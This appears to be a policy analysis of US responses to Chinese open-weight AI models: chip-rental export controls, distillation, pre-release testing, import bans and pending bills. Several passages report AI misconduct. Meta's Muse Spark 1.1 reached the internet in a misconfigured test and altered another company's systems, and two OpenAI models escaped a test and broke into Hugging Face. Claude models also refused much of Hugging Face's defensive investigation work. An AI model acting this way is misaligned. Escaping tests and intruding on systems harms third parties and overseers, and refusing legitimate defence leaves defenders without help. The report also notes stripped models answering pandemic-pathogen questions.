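The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its customers after it receives the chips. An operator in Thailand that bought chips to serve local banks would need a licence before letting Moonshot use a large number of them. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. BIS also required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempted American companies that meet reporting conditions.

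BIS did not make an exception for customers that plan to publish their models, so it treats Moonshot and DeepSeek the same as a Chinese company that keeps its models secret. The restrictions do not target American open developers such as Meta, which can train on as many chips as they can afford.

Early signs suggest that the rule matters to Chinese developers. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot gave up a plan to use Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected delays in training his company's next models and said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that overseas rentals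 could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Chips already inside China are harder to reach. In July Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used such chips in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company had signed a deal for 32 servers with banned chips inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have reached China, according to a news site's summary of its findings (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may move training into China and use overseas data centres to run the finished models.

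The government has not been consistent about chip sales either. In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping its H200 chip to China, but that was the company's decision.

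The licence requirement also appears not to cover a data centre in Texas that bought its chips in the United States, because BIS attached the requirement to exports, reexports and transfers of chips abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the existing rules, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

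Some critics doubt that chip controls can achieve much against open models. An August 2026 essay in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers everywhere build on one another's published work. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued the same month that computing power had become the deciding factor because Chinese and American models were now so close.

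These views conflict less than they seem to. Even if the controls only buy time, NTIA's plan for monitoring open models depended on having that time. The controls do not affect models that are already public.

### During development: copying American models

A developer that is short of chips can get by with fewer through distillation, which means training on a rival model's answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable through a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of reaching the model to avoid detection. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already been asking for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

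Developers of closed models can act without waiting for the government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. One stops customers from editing a conversation's history, which they could do to make a model reveal the reasoning behind its answers. That reasoning is valuable to someone copying the model because a new model can learn from it how to work through a problem, not just what the answer is.

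A bipartisan group in Congress has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against distillation. A sponsor complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that copying rewards theft over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would help closed developers protect themselves but would not punish anyone.

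In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and asks the government to put Chinese laboratories implicated in distillation on the Entity List. She argues that these measures would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. Zhou found that the government had taken no such action by mid-October.

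An Entity List designation would have a limited effect on a developer of open-weight models. Suppliers would need a licence to send the company chips, but Chinese companies mostly cannot get the best ones anyway. Americans could still download the company's models, because the list restricts only what is sent to a company. The company could also still download American open models, which are outside the EAR. The designation might still deter cloud providers and investors.

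In an open letter published on Nvidia's website in July 2026, companies warned against an excessive response to distillation. They described it as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asked the government to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Kratsios similarly distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft. The two are hard to tell apart because a developer sees only the questions sent to its model. A thousand accounts asking hard mathematics problems might belong to students or to a laboratory copying the model.

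A broad ban would also bind American open developers, while a company in Beijing that already hides its identity could carry on. Narrow measures against fraudulent accounts avoid this problem because they target the deception. They would slow Chinese open models only to the extent that those models depend on copying, and the public evidence on that is still circumstantial. They could not remove anything from models already published.

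### Before release: testing and licences

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 led to the government's voluntary review of unreleased models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, whether from Moonshot or from American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign responded to some officials' suggestions of export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

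MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea. He argues only that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it plans to publish the weights. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. An outside testing company set up a security test wrongly, which let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing it from testing because of a business decision about how to release it.

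The argument is persuasive, and open models arguably need the tests even more than closed ones, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

Opponents object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. In July, Lawfare pointed to research showing that removing them is quick and easy. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave them out.

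That reply underrates the difference, because a closed developer can watch for such attempts and cut off the account. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, because the government needs to know what someone who means harm could do with the weights. A developer could respond to a bad result by removing the dangerous ability itself, as Moonshot says it did with some of K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

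A review has little effect unless failing it has consequences. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review mandatory, include open models and ban models that fail. This would in effect require a licence to publish an American open model, which raises the constitutional difficulties that Vagle's proposed safeguards are meant to address. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government would have to use that power on open models before they are published.

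Others would use such a power sparingly. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, an open-source developer's personal website, compares AI with cars, where separate rules bind manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve them alcohol, each according to the decisions they control. The essay treats blocking a release as a much stronger step, to be taken rarely. A 2025 essay in Just Security opposes export controls on open models on the grounds that they are porous, but it would have developers choose how to release each model based on its risks.

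A capability test would also avoid the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold, which is that no open model is known to have reached it. The test would have to account for models that are already public, since refusing a licence for a model no better at hacking than K3.1 Pro would keep little from attackers.

A licence requirement would ordinarily bind only American developers and others within reach of American law. MacCarthy therefore proposes requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to comply before it can enter the American market. He thinks this would also give the United States more leverage in its talks with China on AI safety. A company that sells access to its models or support for them in the United States would have a reason to comply, but a Chinese developer that earns nothing from American users could publish its model anyway. The government would have to deal with that model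 after release.

### After release: Chinese models in the United States

Zhou writes that the US government had not banned Chinese open models by mid-October 2026, and describes a mixture of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. A purchasing ban is the easiest to enforce, since an agency can tell its own staff and contractors which models to avoid. It does not affect private companies, and MacCarthy says many American start-ups use Chinese models.

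Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a much broader bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, so an American who downloaded a Kimi model could be committing an offence.

BIS could not impose a ban like this through the EAR, because the EAR control exports and downloading a Chinese model is an import. The Commerce Department has a separate power to block foreign technology that threatens national security, which it used in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. But Kaspersky's software stayed connected to the company, which could send updates to customers' computers. A model can run on an American server without any connection to its developer, so the government would have to show that the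 file itself was dangerous, as it could be if the developer had trained hidden faults into the model.

The usual objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share weights around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that attackers still need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them. An American ban could reach Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

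The size of the model decides who is right. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even if a user compresses them to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, and one H100 holds 8 × 10^10, so the model needs at least

*1.4 × 10^12 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 17.5*,

or 18 chips, just to hold the weights. Few people own that much equipment. Most American users would have to rent it, which makes the cloud provider a real chokepoint for the largest models. Smaller models run on a laptop, and no provider is involved. Foreign attackers can rent computers outside the United States, as MacCarthy acknowledges. He sees cooperation with China and other countries as the only remedy for that.

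A ban would therefore work best against ordinary American businesses, which are the users least likely to cause harm and would lose a cheap alternative to closed models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese cars rapidly took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because the tariffs protect factory jobs at home and a ban on free models would have no similar effect, but it illustrates that closing the American market cannot stop other countries from choosing Chinese products.

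Brookings also describes a case in which a Chinese open model helped an American company defend itself. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from carrying one out. The company then got useful answers from a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. Developers of closed models could vet defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them, but this would be little help to a company that had not applied before an attack.

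The supply of Chinese open models depends more on Beijing than on Washington. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. If it stopped its companies from publishing, American users would keep the Chinese models they have but get no new ones, whatever Congress did.

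### Leaving open models alone

The open letter of 24 July 2026 is the best-known case against restrictions. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, added its name a few days after the first 25 companies, according to CEPA. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that if everyone depended on a few closed models, a fault or break-in at one company could affect many users.

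The letter leaves room for some regulation. It favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and opposes "premature restrictions", but does not say what evidence would make a restriction timely. NTIA had acknowledged that such evidence may emerge only after someone has developed or released a dangerous model. Testing models before release could provide some of it before anyone is harmed, and the letter does not rule out such tests.

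Brookings argues that if American rules penalise open models, closed developers will dominate at home and other countries will lead in open ones, because people around the world will adopt the best model available, wherever it comes from. This is a serious objection to any measure that binds only American developers. A licence requirement that delayed Meta for three months would not delay Moonshot, and customers in Brazil or Kenya would have three more months to build their products on Kimi.

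The United States lost its lead in open models even though BIS never restricted American open weights. By 2026, almost all the leading open models were Chinese. Other factors must explain this, such as the commercial appeal of keeping a strong model closed. Avoiding restrictions may keep the United States from falling further behind, but it is unlikely to restore the lead by itself.

For that reason, the proposals to support American open models may matter more than the arguments against restricting them. The letter calls for the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that it does not leave the global market to China. In September a bill to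 promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Government support for American open-weight models could influence people whom restrictions cannot. A developer in Nairobi who would ignore an American ban, for example, might willingly switch to a better American model. Support would not remove the dangerous models already in circulation, and an attacker would still choose whichever model had the fewest safeguards. If the government paid for an American model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would also share responsibility for what people did with it. It could make safety testing a condition of the funding, which would avoid most of the constitutional problems of requiring a licence.

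Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes keeping a mix of open and closed models, abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and focusing instead on the companies that provide access to models. A cloud provider that runs an open model for thousands of customers can watch for misuse much as the developer of a closed model can. It cannot see what people do on their own machines, but few people run the largest models that way.

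### Bills in Congress

The main bills affect different parties, and several would impose no duty on developers at all.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | Ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it | Introduced January 2025 | People and companies in the United States |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026 | Cloud providers and their foreign customers |
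| "Kill switch" bill | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled July 2026 | Developers within reach of US law |
| China AI Power Report Act | Require yearly reports on Chinese AI, including its models | Introduced August 2026 | The Commerce and State Departments |
| Bill on American open-source models | Promote American open models and publicise risks of Chinese ones | Advanced by early September 2026 | No developers |
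| Bill on distillation guidance | Have a standards agency advise on preventing copying | Made public October 2026 | No developers |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Act against foreign copying of American models | Not passed by mid-November 2026 | Mainly foreign companies |

The China AI Power Report Act is one of four bills on export controls and Chinese technology from Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) says the first report would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law and would compare China's AI capabilities with those of the United States and its partners. Of the four bills, this one comes closest to the monitoring that NTIA recommended in 2024. But the reports would cover open models only as part of Chinese AI, and a yearly report would be slow when the best open model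 may be only a few months behind.

Hawley's bill and the "kill switch" bill could affect publication most directly. Hawley's proposed ban on exporting AI to China might cover an American developer that posts weights where Chinese users can download them, depending on what counts as an export. The "kill switch" bill could stop a release only if the government learned of the model in time. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and each will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.
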